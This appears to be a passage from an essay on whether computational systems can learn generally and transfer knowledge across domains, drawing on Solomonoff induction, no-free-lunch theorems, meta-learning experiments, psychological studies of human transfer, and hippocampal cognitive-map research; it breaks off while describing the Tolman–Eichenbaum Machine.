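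IFLScience's *New "Biological Data Center" Uses Millions Of Living Human Brain Cells* (2026) says that the machines can play Pong and the shooting game Doom, and that their creators hope for much more. Playing two video games is far from the general intelligence made from neurons that Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 might in theory arrive before AGI.

Some researchers work with organoids instead, which are small three-dimensional lumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Their neurons can form many more kinds of connection than neurons in a flat layer can. In 2023 a team at Indiana University used an organoid to help tell speakers apart by their vowels. The team trained only the conventional software that interpreted the organoid's activity.

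Neither the original DishBrain study nor the comparison with reinforcement learning tested whether a culture could transfer what it learned, because every culture in them played only Pong. Playing both Pong and Doom wouldn't demonstrate transfer either, since each game could be learned separately. To test for transfer, researchers would have to train some cultures on Pong, give others the same amount of stimulation without a game, and then see which group learned a second game faster. Because the cultures forget so quickly, both games would have to fit into one session. A sensible first step would be to test transfer to a slight variation of Pong, such as one with a smaller paddle or with the ball coming from the other side.

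## The case that general learning is a computational task

Software overtook the cultured neurons at Pong after enough practice, but learning one game doesn't show that a program can learn generally. Anyone who thinks computers can learn generally has to explain how a single procedure could handle subjects its programmers never considered. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a way to build a machine that could do this.

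### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested that programmers write something like a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to write an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case the starting program might be fairly easy to write. A teacher would then use rewards and punishments to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Because this is a slow way to teach, Turing also wanted the machine to obey instructions in a symbolic language.

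Finding a good child machine would take trial and error. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can see the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. He had taught one child machine a few things, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

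Turing also anticipated the objection that a machine with fixed rules can't really learn. He replied that the rules determining how the machine responds to every possible history never change, but they can govern lesser rules that do. He compared this to the United States Constitution. In a modern neural network, the arithmetic stays fixed like the constitution, while the weights can change like ordinary laws.

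His proposal assumes that some program has the abilities of an educated adult, so that there is something for the education to produce.

### The argument from physics

The main reason to think that such a program exists comes from physics. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the argument, set it out in three steps:

1. The brain is a physical system of finite size.
2. It changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time t according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
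3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.

David Deutsch proposed the principle in 1985. He specified a quantum computer because a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a quantum system. But a Turing machine can calculate the probability of each possible output of a quantum computer, although this may take exponentially longer. Ordinary quantum effects would therefore make the brain harder to simulate but not uncomputable, which is why Penrose had to look for new physics.

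If the argument is sound, some program can carry knowledge between domains as well as a person can. The principle is unproved, and Landgrebe and Smith add that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which apply to artificial or idealised settings. This is fair, but anyone who accepts that the brain is physical and still rejects the conclusion has to suppose that something in the brain is uncomputable, which Landgrebe and Smith don't claim.

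Their main objection is that nobody could obtain the data for such a simulation. It would require H, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and data on the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but a program can exist even if nobody can find it that way. Rapaport distinguishes between simulating an agent, which requires only producing the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulating it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. He thinks AGI needs only some level of simulation. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that describes such systems as "algorithmic".

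Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. A brain is not such a model either. A perfect simulation of Martin Elliott's brain, shown the motor race through a camera, would have noticed the same resemblance to his operating theatre that he did.

The argument from physics is therefore a good reason to think that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't prove that one does or help anyone find it.

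### What a neural network can represent

Some defenders of AI appeal instead to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989 and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved independently in a more general form. Take any continuous function f, a closed and bounded region K of possible inputs, and a margin of error ε. The theorem guarantees that some network with a single hidden layer,

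g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

stays within ε of f everywhere in K. Here A, b and C contain the network's weights. Each hidden unit applies the function σ, which can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

To see why this works, suppose σ rises steeply from 0 to 1. One hidden unit can switch on at x = 2, and another, with a negative weight, can cancel it from x = 3 onwards. Together they produce a bump between 2 and 3. With enough narrow bumps of the right heights, a network can approximate any continuous curve, much as a bar chart can.

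Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out its limits. It doesn't show that training will find the right weights. It applies only inside K, whereas living things keep meeting situations outside any fixed region. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt there is one because complex systems are non-ergodic.

They are right about training and about the region. A network that matches a curve between 0 and 10 could output anything at 11. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous curve on a closed interval, which does not show that polynomials can think. The doubt about whether there is a stable function to learn is weaker, because if a person's reply depends on everything said earlier in a conversation, the network's input can include the whole conversation. But the set of possible inputs is then enormous, and no training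 set could cover more than a tiny part of it. A theory of general learning therefore has to explain how a learner gets from the examples it has seen to cases it hasn't.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to show that no learner can generalise better than any other. Suppose that every mushroom on an island is either red or brown and spotted or plain, and that each of the four kinds is either edible or poisonous. A learner has tested three kinds and must guess whether the plain brown ones are edible.

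There are 2⁴ = 16 possible islands. Whatever the three tests show, exactly two islands fit the results, one where the plain brown mushroom is edible and one where it is poisonous. Every method of guessing is therefore right on 8 of the 16 islands. A learner that continues the patterns it has seen does no better than one that always predicts the opposite.

Now suppose that edibility depends only on colour, only on spots, or on neither, in which case all four kinds are alike. Six of the islands fit this description. A learner that chooses the simplest rule consistent with its tests will be right on all six. For example, if it finds that both red kinds are poisonous and the spotted brown kind is edible, it will conclude that brown mushrooms are edible. The same preference for simple rules makes it wrong on eight of the other ten islands.

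In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues respond to the theorem by arguing that real problems are more like the six islands than the full 16. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. There are too few short programs for most possible data to have one, so fewer than one in 500 files of a given length can be shortened by even ten bits. But the data people care about usually have a lot of structure. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real learning problems share much of this structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it well.

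*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains why the structure might be so widespread. A monkey typing at random on a typewriter would have to get every letter of Shakespeare right, while a monkey at a computer would only have to type a program that prints Shakespeare. Since that program can be shorter than the plays, the second monkey would probably succeed much sooner. Likewise, data from a computational process with some randomness will contain certain patterns far more often than pure chance would produce. Bloem thinks almost any data we could hope to analyse by computer comes from such a process, and on that assumption the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies.

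On the computational account, learning across domains is possible because different domains share some structure. In both chemistry and chess, some patterns repeat, large things consist of smaller ones, and a few rules account for many cases, so a learner that favours simple rules can exploit this structure in either. Logic doesn't guarantee that the world is like this, but brains have to assume it too, because the theorem applies to every learner, whatever its material.

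### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into an exact method of prediction. His learner considers every program p that a universal Turing machine U can run, and gives it a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of getting that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a sequence x is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

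M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every p for which U(p) begins with x.

To predict the next symbol a, the learner calculates M(xa) / M(x), where xa is the sequence x followed by a.

Suppose that the digits so far are 010101, and that only three programs fit them (in reality there are infinitely many):

- A is 10 bits long and prints 01 for ever.
- B is 13 bits long and prints 01 three times, followed by endless 1s.
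- C is 14 bits long and prints 01 four times, followed by endless 1s.

A, B and C have weights in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1. A and C predict that the next digit will be 0, and B predicts 1, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 17/19, about 89%. If a 0 appears, the learner drops B. A and C both predict that a 1 comes next, but they disagree about the digit after it. For that digit, the learner gives A's prediction a probability of 16/17, about 94%. The learner never rules C out just for being longer, but C starts with less weight and needs evidence to overtake A.

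Solomonoff proved that this method learns any computable source of data. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for the source μ. The expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over an endless sequence, total at most K(μ) ln 2. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this is about 693. Since the total is finite, the errors eventually shrink towards zero. The method needs no information about the subject matter, and the guarantee doesn't require the source to be ergodic. If the source is extremely complex, however, the bound on the total error may be too high to be useful.

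The theory also suggests that transfer is the reuse of parts of a program the learner has already found. Suppose that describing a pit stop takes 1,000 bits, and so does describing a hospital handover. If the two share enough structure, a learner that already has the description of a pit stop might need only 300 more bits for the handover. Roughly speaking, the total error on handovers would then be at most about 208 for a learner with enough experience of pit stops, compared with 693 for a beginner. Surface differences also take bits to describe, but they don't prevent the learner from reusing the structure.

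No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. There are infinitely many programs, and some run for ever without printing another symbol. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can always identify these. Solomonoff's ideal learner is therefore not an algorithm, but this doesn't show that brains can learn more generally than computers, because there is no evidence that brains can carry out the method either. For both, the important question is how well an approximation can work.

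Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor. It uses only programs up to a certain length, stops each one after a fixed number of steps and limits the length of the output. As these limits rise, its predictions approach Solomonoff's. But even a 100-bit limit on program length allows more than 10³⁰ programs, far too many to try.

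Practical approximations use shortcuts. The Speed Prior gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Context Tree Weighting considers only models in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones, and it averages over all of these efficiently. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues used this method in a program that learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. The program's method was general enough to learn all of these games, but it learned each one from scratch, so nothing it learned in one game helped with the next.

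### Two ways to measure intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

summed over every computable environment μ that pays a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. Simple environments count for more. If the shortest program for one environment is ten bits longer than that for another, it has about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable, and the ranking of agents also depends on the choice of universal machine.

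François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise its skill at a task as high as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, but one needs 100 games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

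Chollet also rejected averaging over all computable environments. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem and argued that human intelligence is general only within the range of tasks that people encounter. In the same paper he presented the ARC tests, which he designed to measure efficiency on new tasks of that kind.

Learning speed affects Legg and Hutter's score, since an agent that learns slowly will miss some rewards. But a machine whose programmers had stored good answers for thousands of simple environments could score highly without learning much, and Chollet's definition would count that stored knowledge against it. His definition is therefore more useful for studying transfer, which is about what a learner can do beyond its preparation. Neither definition specifies what the learner is made of. Jaeger would presumably consider both inadequate, because neither requires the learner to choose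 its own goals.

### Learning how to learn

Turing left open how much machinery the blank notebook would need. Researchers can now produce much of that machinery through training too. In meta-learning, a system practises on many different tasks and gets better at learning new ones.

Suppose someone trains a network to predict coin tosses, and each training sequence comes from a different bent coin. Some coins nearly always land heads, others nearly always tails, and every bias in between is equally common. Memorising old coins doesn't help, so the network has to estimate each new coin's bias from its first few tosses. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), and training pushes the network towards that formula although nobody programmed it. After seven heads in eight tosses of a new coin, a well-trained network will predict heads with a probability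 of about 80%. It learns about the new coin without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

The same reasoning applies to sources more complicated than coins. With enough capacity and perfect training, a network predicts the average of what each possible source would predict, weighted by how common the source was in training and how well it fits the sequence so far. If the training sources were all possible programs, in the proportions Solomonoff specified, the network would approximate his ideal learner.

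Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs in a tiny language of seven instructions. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the output better. The researchers then tested the trained networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They call the transfer remarkable, but describe the gain in accuracy as small for the transformers, which use the type of architecture behind most language models. In separate experiments, transformers trained directly on simpler data sources or on the 15 tasks failed on sequences four times as long as those in training.

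Bloem used random neural networks instead of random programs to generate the training data. Passing random characters through three untrained networks made the text partly predictable but still meaningless. A transformer trained on this text predicted six simple kinds of data better than chance without further training, and larger models did better. The transformer sometimes beat a standard method that predicts each character from the few before it. Bloem also found that this training helped models learn faster and generalise better when later trained on real data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used patterns from grids of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. Training on these patterns before ordinary language training helped more than training on web text first.

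In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks from random weights, a proposer that generates programs and a predictor that learns to predict their output. Most random programs produce nothing interesting, so the proposer is rewarded for programs that would push the predictor's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Random noise earns little reward because, although it is unpredictable, the predictor learns nothing lasting from it. By round 512 the proposer had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence. Random sampling would have taken an expected 53,000 rounds at least.

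As Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power, the first network got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although it had trained on none of them. Progress was much slower with random programs and no second network. The first network could also learn new tasks from examples. When shown pairs of numbers with their sums, it first predicted the most common bytes, then copied earlier ones. It added the lower half of the binary digits correctly after about four examples, and the upper half after eight. However, Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, and their models had fewer than 25 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

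*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) used a larger model, with about 300 million weights. Each training sequence came from a new artificial "language". In each language, a few dozen hidden quantities influenced one another at random, and the state of eight of them determined the next byte. Some quantities changed at every step and others only occasionally, so events could have effects much later. The training data contained no text from any real language.

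Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and measured its uncertainty in bits per byte. Guessing at random among the 256 possible bytes corresponds to 8 bits, and choosing between two equally likely ones to 1 bit. After a million bytes of a language (equivalent to about 200,000 English words), the model's uncertainty had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, with its weights fixed throughout. The same model predicted computer code, molecules, proteins, DNA, piano music and speech better than three standard compression methods. For speech, it needed 4.18 bits per byte, compared with 4.90 for the best of the three.

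This is far transfer by any ordinary standard, although the model carried over a way of learning rather than a body of facts. Roli and colleagues could object that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed the artificial languages to share some statistical features of real text, and chose the training settings based on how well the model did on natural language. But the designers didn't define any Hindi words for the model or tell it what a protein was. Whatever it learned about those domains came from the data it was given. Its predictions were worse than those of modern language models, and its ability to predict English text doesn't mean that it could answer a question.

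The model falls far short of Solomonoff's ideal learner on the binary digits of π. A short program can print these digits, so the ideal learner would eventually predict them almost perfectly, but even after a million digits the model still predicted them no better than chance.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much harm such imperfections can do. If imperfect training makes a network's predictions 0.01 bits worse than the ideal over a whole sequence, averaged over the training sources, then the extra total squared error, averaged the same way, is at most about 0.007. But on a source that supplied only about one training sequence in a million, the ideal learner's total squared error would be at most 14, while the network's could run into the thousands. Such a source adds so little to the average that training may never correct the network's mistakes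 on it.

A network can therefore perform excellently on average and terribly in unusual situations, much as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. In Li and Teng's theory, though, developers can reduce the error by training more on those situations. If they raised that source's share of the training data to 1% and training came equally close to the ideal, the network's total error on it would be below 9. This works only for unusual situations that developers have thought of or can generate in advance.

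### Is learning from people intractable?

These experiments don't show how much computation it would take to match a person. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the amount is infeasibly large. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so their objection isn't about biology. They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her program only has to do slightly better than random guessing.

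Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. They promise that either some efficient program below a given size gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. The proof then runs as follows:

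1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works for any source of examples.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviour.
3. Run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, no good program does.
5. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since that is impossible, she can't have such a method.

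Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy". They say it will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it appears, and predict that rigorous tests will reveal this.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in what corresponds to the first step. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works for human behaviour, not for every possible source of examples, and human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people who play chess normally follow its rules. The proof shows that some sources are too hard to learn from, but it doesn't show that people are among them.

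Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, wouldn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they have been doing since 2012. It would also show that they can't even learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow almost any algorithm, including encryption methods designed so that nobody can work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually carry out such procedures on paper. If the data include the written steps, the rule may be much easier to learn. He adds that a proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, since a method that fails on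 arbitrary data may do well on data that suit it. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

His objection succeeds, and the low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set for Dr Ingenia makes their conclusion harder to believe. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. This is evidence that human behaviour is nothing like the hardest cases, on which the proof depends. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

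Children also acquire human-like behaviour in a few years, largely from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children can do this largely because evolution gave them the right inductive bias. That may be true, but then the task is feasible for a learner with that bias, and their proof doesn't show that engineers couldn't give a program an equally effective one.

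## How well do people and brains transfer knowledge?

For more than a century, psychologists have tested how well people carry learning from one task to another, and people do much worse than several arguments against machines suggest. Those arguments compare machines with living minds that cope easily with the unfamiliar. Roli and colleagues credit people and crows with an ability to improvise that no algorithm has, and Landgrebe and Smith think brains can respond well to new situations without preparation.

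### Practice on one task

Around 1900, schools claimed that lessons in any subject improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Five people practised marking every word containing both e and s in a book until they had improved considerably. Before and after this training, they also searched for other things, such as words containing i and t, misspelled words, or the letter A in a jumble of capitals.

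Only part of the improvement carried over. Speed improved more than accuracy, perhaps because people had learned useful eye-movement habits. Accuracy rose most for the pairs s–p and e–r, each of which shares a letter with the trained pair. Eight other people took three of the tests twice without training and became 5% to 14% faster, so some of the gain in speed wasn't transfer. In another experiment, a subject, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and by the end took 30% less time and made half as many errors. When W. marked other parts of speech, the time fell only from about 43 minutes to 41, and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

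Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only through elements the tasks share. They admitted that their experiments were rough and tested only a handful of people, but psychologists still use the theory. Its weak point is that "element" is vague. If only things like letters and eye movements count, far transfer should be rare. If abstract patterns also count, a pit stop and a hospital handover share several elements, and the theory resembles the computational account, in which transfer means reusing part of a program.

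### The fortress and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied the transfer of an idea instead of a skill. Students were asked to save an imaginary patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Of 50 students who received no help, 8% thought of it.

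Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them contain mines that only a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Gick and Holyoak told these students that the story might give them hints, and 76% of them proposed the converging rays. A single example from a remote domain made the students more than nine times as likely to find the solution.

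To use the story, a student has to match the fortress with the tumour, the army with the rays, and the roads with the directions the rays could come from. The match is imperfect because the mines threaten the army, whereas strong rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. Some students read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to put on an impressive parade. Only 49% of them solved the medical problem. Both stories had the same solution, so students evidently benefited when the general's problem also resembled the doctor's.

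Much of the success depended on the hint. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the tumour problem. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 did, and 12 of the 15 said that using the stories hadn't occurred to them. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well. These numbers are small, but Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that a hint made a significant difference. When Gick and Holyoak left out the irrelevant stories, 43% of students found the solution without a hint, and 76% had found it by the end.

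Most of the students could therefore apply the idea once they knew where to look, but they had trouble noticing that it applied. Fodor thought it a mystery how a computational mind could pick out the relevant facts from everything it knows. These students often failed to pick out a relevant story they had learned a few minutes earlier.

Jaeger might reply that these students, unlike Elliott, had nothing at stake. Gick and Holyoak tested a mild version of this idea by having some students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story. They found that 35% of these students noticed the analogy without a hint, the same share as among students who read the story first. A lasting concern may still help, since ten minutes with an imaginary patient is much less than years of responsibility for real ones. But for most of the students, having a metabolism and an unsolved problem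 wasn't enough to notice the analogy without a hint.

Analogies can also mislead. When students had to find their own way of capturing the fortress, many suggested sending small groups down the same road one after another. Of those students, 42% then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. Spreading out the treatment wouldn't work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour.

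Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to increase useful transfer. Asking students to summarise a single story, or telling them the principle behind it, helped little, but giving them two stories to compare worked better. The second might be about a firefighter who puts out a burning oil well with many small hoses. Students who described what the stories had in common often arrived at a general rule, or schema, such as "split the force and let the parts converge". The better their rule, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) later investigated the limits of this effect, and Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to promote such transfer.

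Teachers and textbooks routinely supply both the hints and the comparisons. Someone who asks a language model to apply an idea from one field to a problem in another also gives it a hint. To compare people and machines fairly, researchers would have to give both the same hint or no hint.

### Does mental exercise help in general?

Using a particular idea in a new situation is one kind of transfer. Sellers of brain-training games promise another kind, in which practising something mentally demanding makes a person better at thinking in general. Parents sometimes hope for the same from chess or violin lessons.

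*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which each combine many studies. It covered training in working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), video games, music, chess, and games that involve physical exercise, with 332 samples and almost 22,000 people in total. Each effect is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.1 would be 1.5 points.

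Training in working memory improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30. The average effect of all the programmes on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, was 0.12. Sala and colleagues then made two corrections. The first kept only studies whose control group also did something demanding, because people who know they are receiving special training may try harder. This reduced the far-transfer effect to 0.04.

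The second correction was for publication bias. Small studies with disappointing results often remain unpublished, so the small studies that do appear tend to report effects that are too large. One way to correct for this is to fit a line to the results,

gᵢ = a + b × SEᵢ,

where gᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The value of a is then an estimate of what a study with no sampling error would find. With both corrections, the effect on other memory tasks was still 0.19, but the effect on distant abilities was 0.00.

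The effect came out at exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero when there was no clear sign of an effect. This can't have made much difference, because the effect was only 0.04 before they corrected for publication bias. Their conclusion that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition" is too strong, because they looked only at programmes of mental exercise, and only at tests taken immediately after the training.

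The main dispute is over delayed benefits. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 572 first-year pupils in Mainz, Germany. Fifteen of the 31 classes, chosen at random, spent half an hour a day on working-memory exercises for 25 school days, while the others had ordinary lessons. Shortly afterwards, the trained children had better working memory but were no better at anything else. A year later, they were also ahead in geometry, reasoning with patterns and controlling their impulses, by 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school.

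The trial was much larger and longer than most in the field, and the children didn't know they were in an experiment. However, the researchers learned which type of secondary school the children had entered for only 393 of the 572. Eight of the ten exercises also involved visual and spatial memory, so the gain in geometry may be a case of nearer transfer than it looks. Another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it.

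A meta-analysis by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, compared two kinds of exercise. In a span task, people remember a set of items for a short time. In an updating task, they have to keep changing what they remember, for example by saying whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Updating exercises improved abilities outside working memory by 0.12 and span exercises by only 0.008, even though the Mainz children, who seem to have benefited so much, practised span tasks. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The meta-analysis also included studies with any type of control group, so a placebo effect might explain the 0.12, which is the same figure Sala and colleagues found before their corrections.

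Smaller trials also disagree. In the pilot study *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children* (2025), training didn't improve children's reasoning or their ability to switch between tasks. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026), older adults who trained several mental skills became better at remembering to do things at the right moment, such as checking their blood pressure. The 2024 review *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reached that conclusion for athletes. Overall, mental exercise seems to have little or no general effect in the short run, but the Mainz trial is a good reason to look for later effects in young children.

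### What people do carry over

People don't learn every subject from scratch, but most of what they carry between domains seems to be particular pieces of knowledge rather than the general mental strength that brain training aims to build. A child who learns to read with stories about bears can later use the same skill to study law or chemistry. Arithmetic and graphs are nearly as versatile. Sala and colleagues accept that analytic geometry makes calculus easier to learn, because the two overlap, but see no reason why Latin sentence structure would make it easier. They describe the effect of education on general mental ability as modest but fairly consistent. School may help more by teaching knowledge and skills that many subjects share.

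Science provides the most impressive cases of far transfer. Gick and Holyoak mention that scientists have compared blood circulation to a hydraulic system, the atom to a solar system, and gas molecules to billiard balls. These examples are a biased sample, since nobody records the useful analogies that scientists overlooked, and few people remember those that led nowhere. But they show that people sometimes transfer knowledge between domains that have almost nothing in common on the surface.

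Only one person has to notice such an analogy. A teacher can then explain it to a class in a few minutes, just as the staff at Great Ormond Street could follow the new handover procedure without having watched a motor race. Humanity is therefore much better at transfer than a typical person working alone.

People also learn quickly from few examples. Some students used the fortress story after reading it once, but they already knew about armies, roads and explosions.

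### Bees that match smells and colours

Some animals with very small brains can apply a rule to things they have never seen before. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (2001), Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a colour at the entrance and found sugar water if it then chose the arm with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, the bees tended to choose the matching pattern, although they had never been rewarded for doing so. Bees that had learned to match scents also matched colours, which shows that they could transfer the rule from one sense to another.

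Cwyn Solvi and colleagues did a similar experiment with bumblebees in 2020. Some bees learned in the dark, by touch, whether cubes or spheres contained sugar water. They could later pick out the right shape by sight, when a transparent cover kept them from touching it. Bees that had learned by sight could also find the right shape in the dark.

A honeybee's brain has only about a million neurons, so some abstract transfer requires neither language nor a large brain. This fits the view of Roli and colleagues that the roots of improvisation go back to simple organisms. But a program that compares two inputs and chooses the match would be only a few lines long, so the honeybee example doesn't suggest that only organisms can do this kind of transfer.

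### Structure and content in the brain

Neuroscientists have a fairly detailed theory of how brains reuse what they know in a new setting. It concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The hippocampus contains place cells, which each fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Topological Schemas of Memory Spaces* (2018) reports that researchers can use these cells to reconstruct the path an animal has taken. Damage to the hippocampus severely harms memory for events.

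The entorhinal cortex contains grid cells. Each fires at many places, which together form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. When a rat enters a new room, its place cells switch to a new arrangement, but grid cells that fired together in the old room still tend to fire together. This suggests that the entorhinal cortex represents the structure that all rooms share, and the hippocampus connects positions in that structure with the things in a particular room.

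A walk around a block shows why this would be useful. A visitor to a town starts at a café, then walks one block north to a bank, one block east to a school and one block south to a park. She has never used the street that runs west from the park, but she can work out that one block along it will bring her back to the café. In coordinates, the café is at (0, 0), the bank at (0, 1), the school at (1, 1) and the park at (1, 0). Walking one block west subtracts 1 from the first number, which takes her from (1, 0) to (0, 0). The same arithmetic works in every town with a square street plan, so in the next such town she only has to learn what is at each corner.

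Family trees work the same way, with steps such as "mother of" and "father of" in place of north and east. Someone who hears that Peter is Rosa's father and Olga is Peter's mother can infer that Olga is Rosa's grandmother. The names are new, but the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother applies to every family.

There is some evidence that the human brain uses the same region for spatial and non-spatial relations. *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (2017) reports an experiment in which people saw a long series of pictures of objects, with a hidden network determining which object could follow which. When they were scanned the next day, the entorhinal response to a pair of objects depended on how many links separated the two in the network, although the participants hadn't realised there was one. A scan like this can't establish that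 people use such a map when they reason. Other regions must matter too, because comparing a fortress with a tumour requires keeping both in mind, and working memory relies heavily on the frontal and parietal lobes.

### The Tolman–Eichenbaum Machine

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, turned this theory into a neural network that runs on an ordinary computer. They named it after Edward Tolman, who proposed that animals have "cognitive maps", and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus links memories. The network takes walks through many environments that have the same structure but contain different objects, and it has to predict what it will meet next. At each step it does the following:

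1. It updates its code for its position. If g is the present code and the next move is a, the new code is f(Wₐg), where Wₐ is a set of weights for that type of move and f is a simple function.
2. It searches its memory for whatever it has met at that position before.
3. It predicts that object and finds out whether it was right.
4. It stores a link between the position and the object that is really there.

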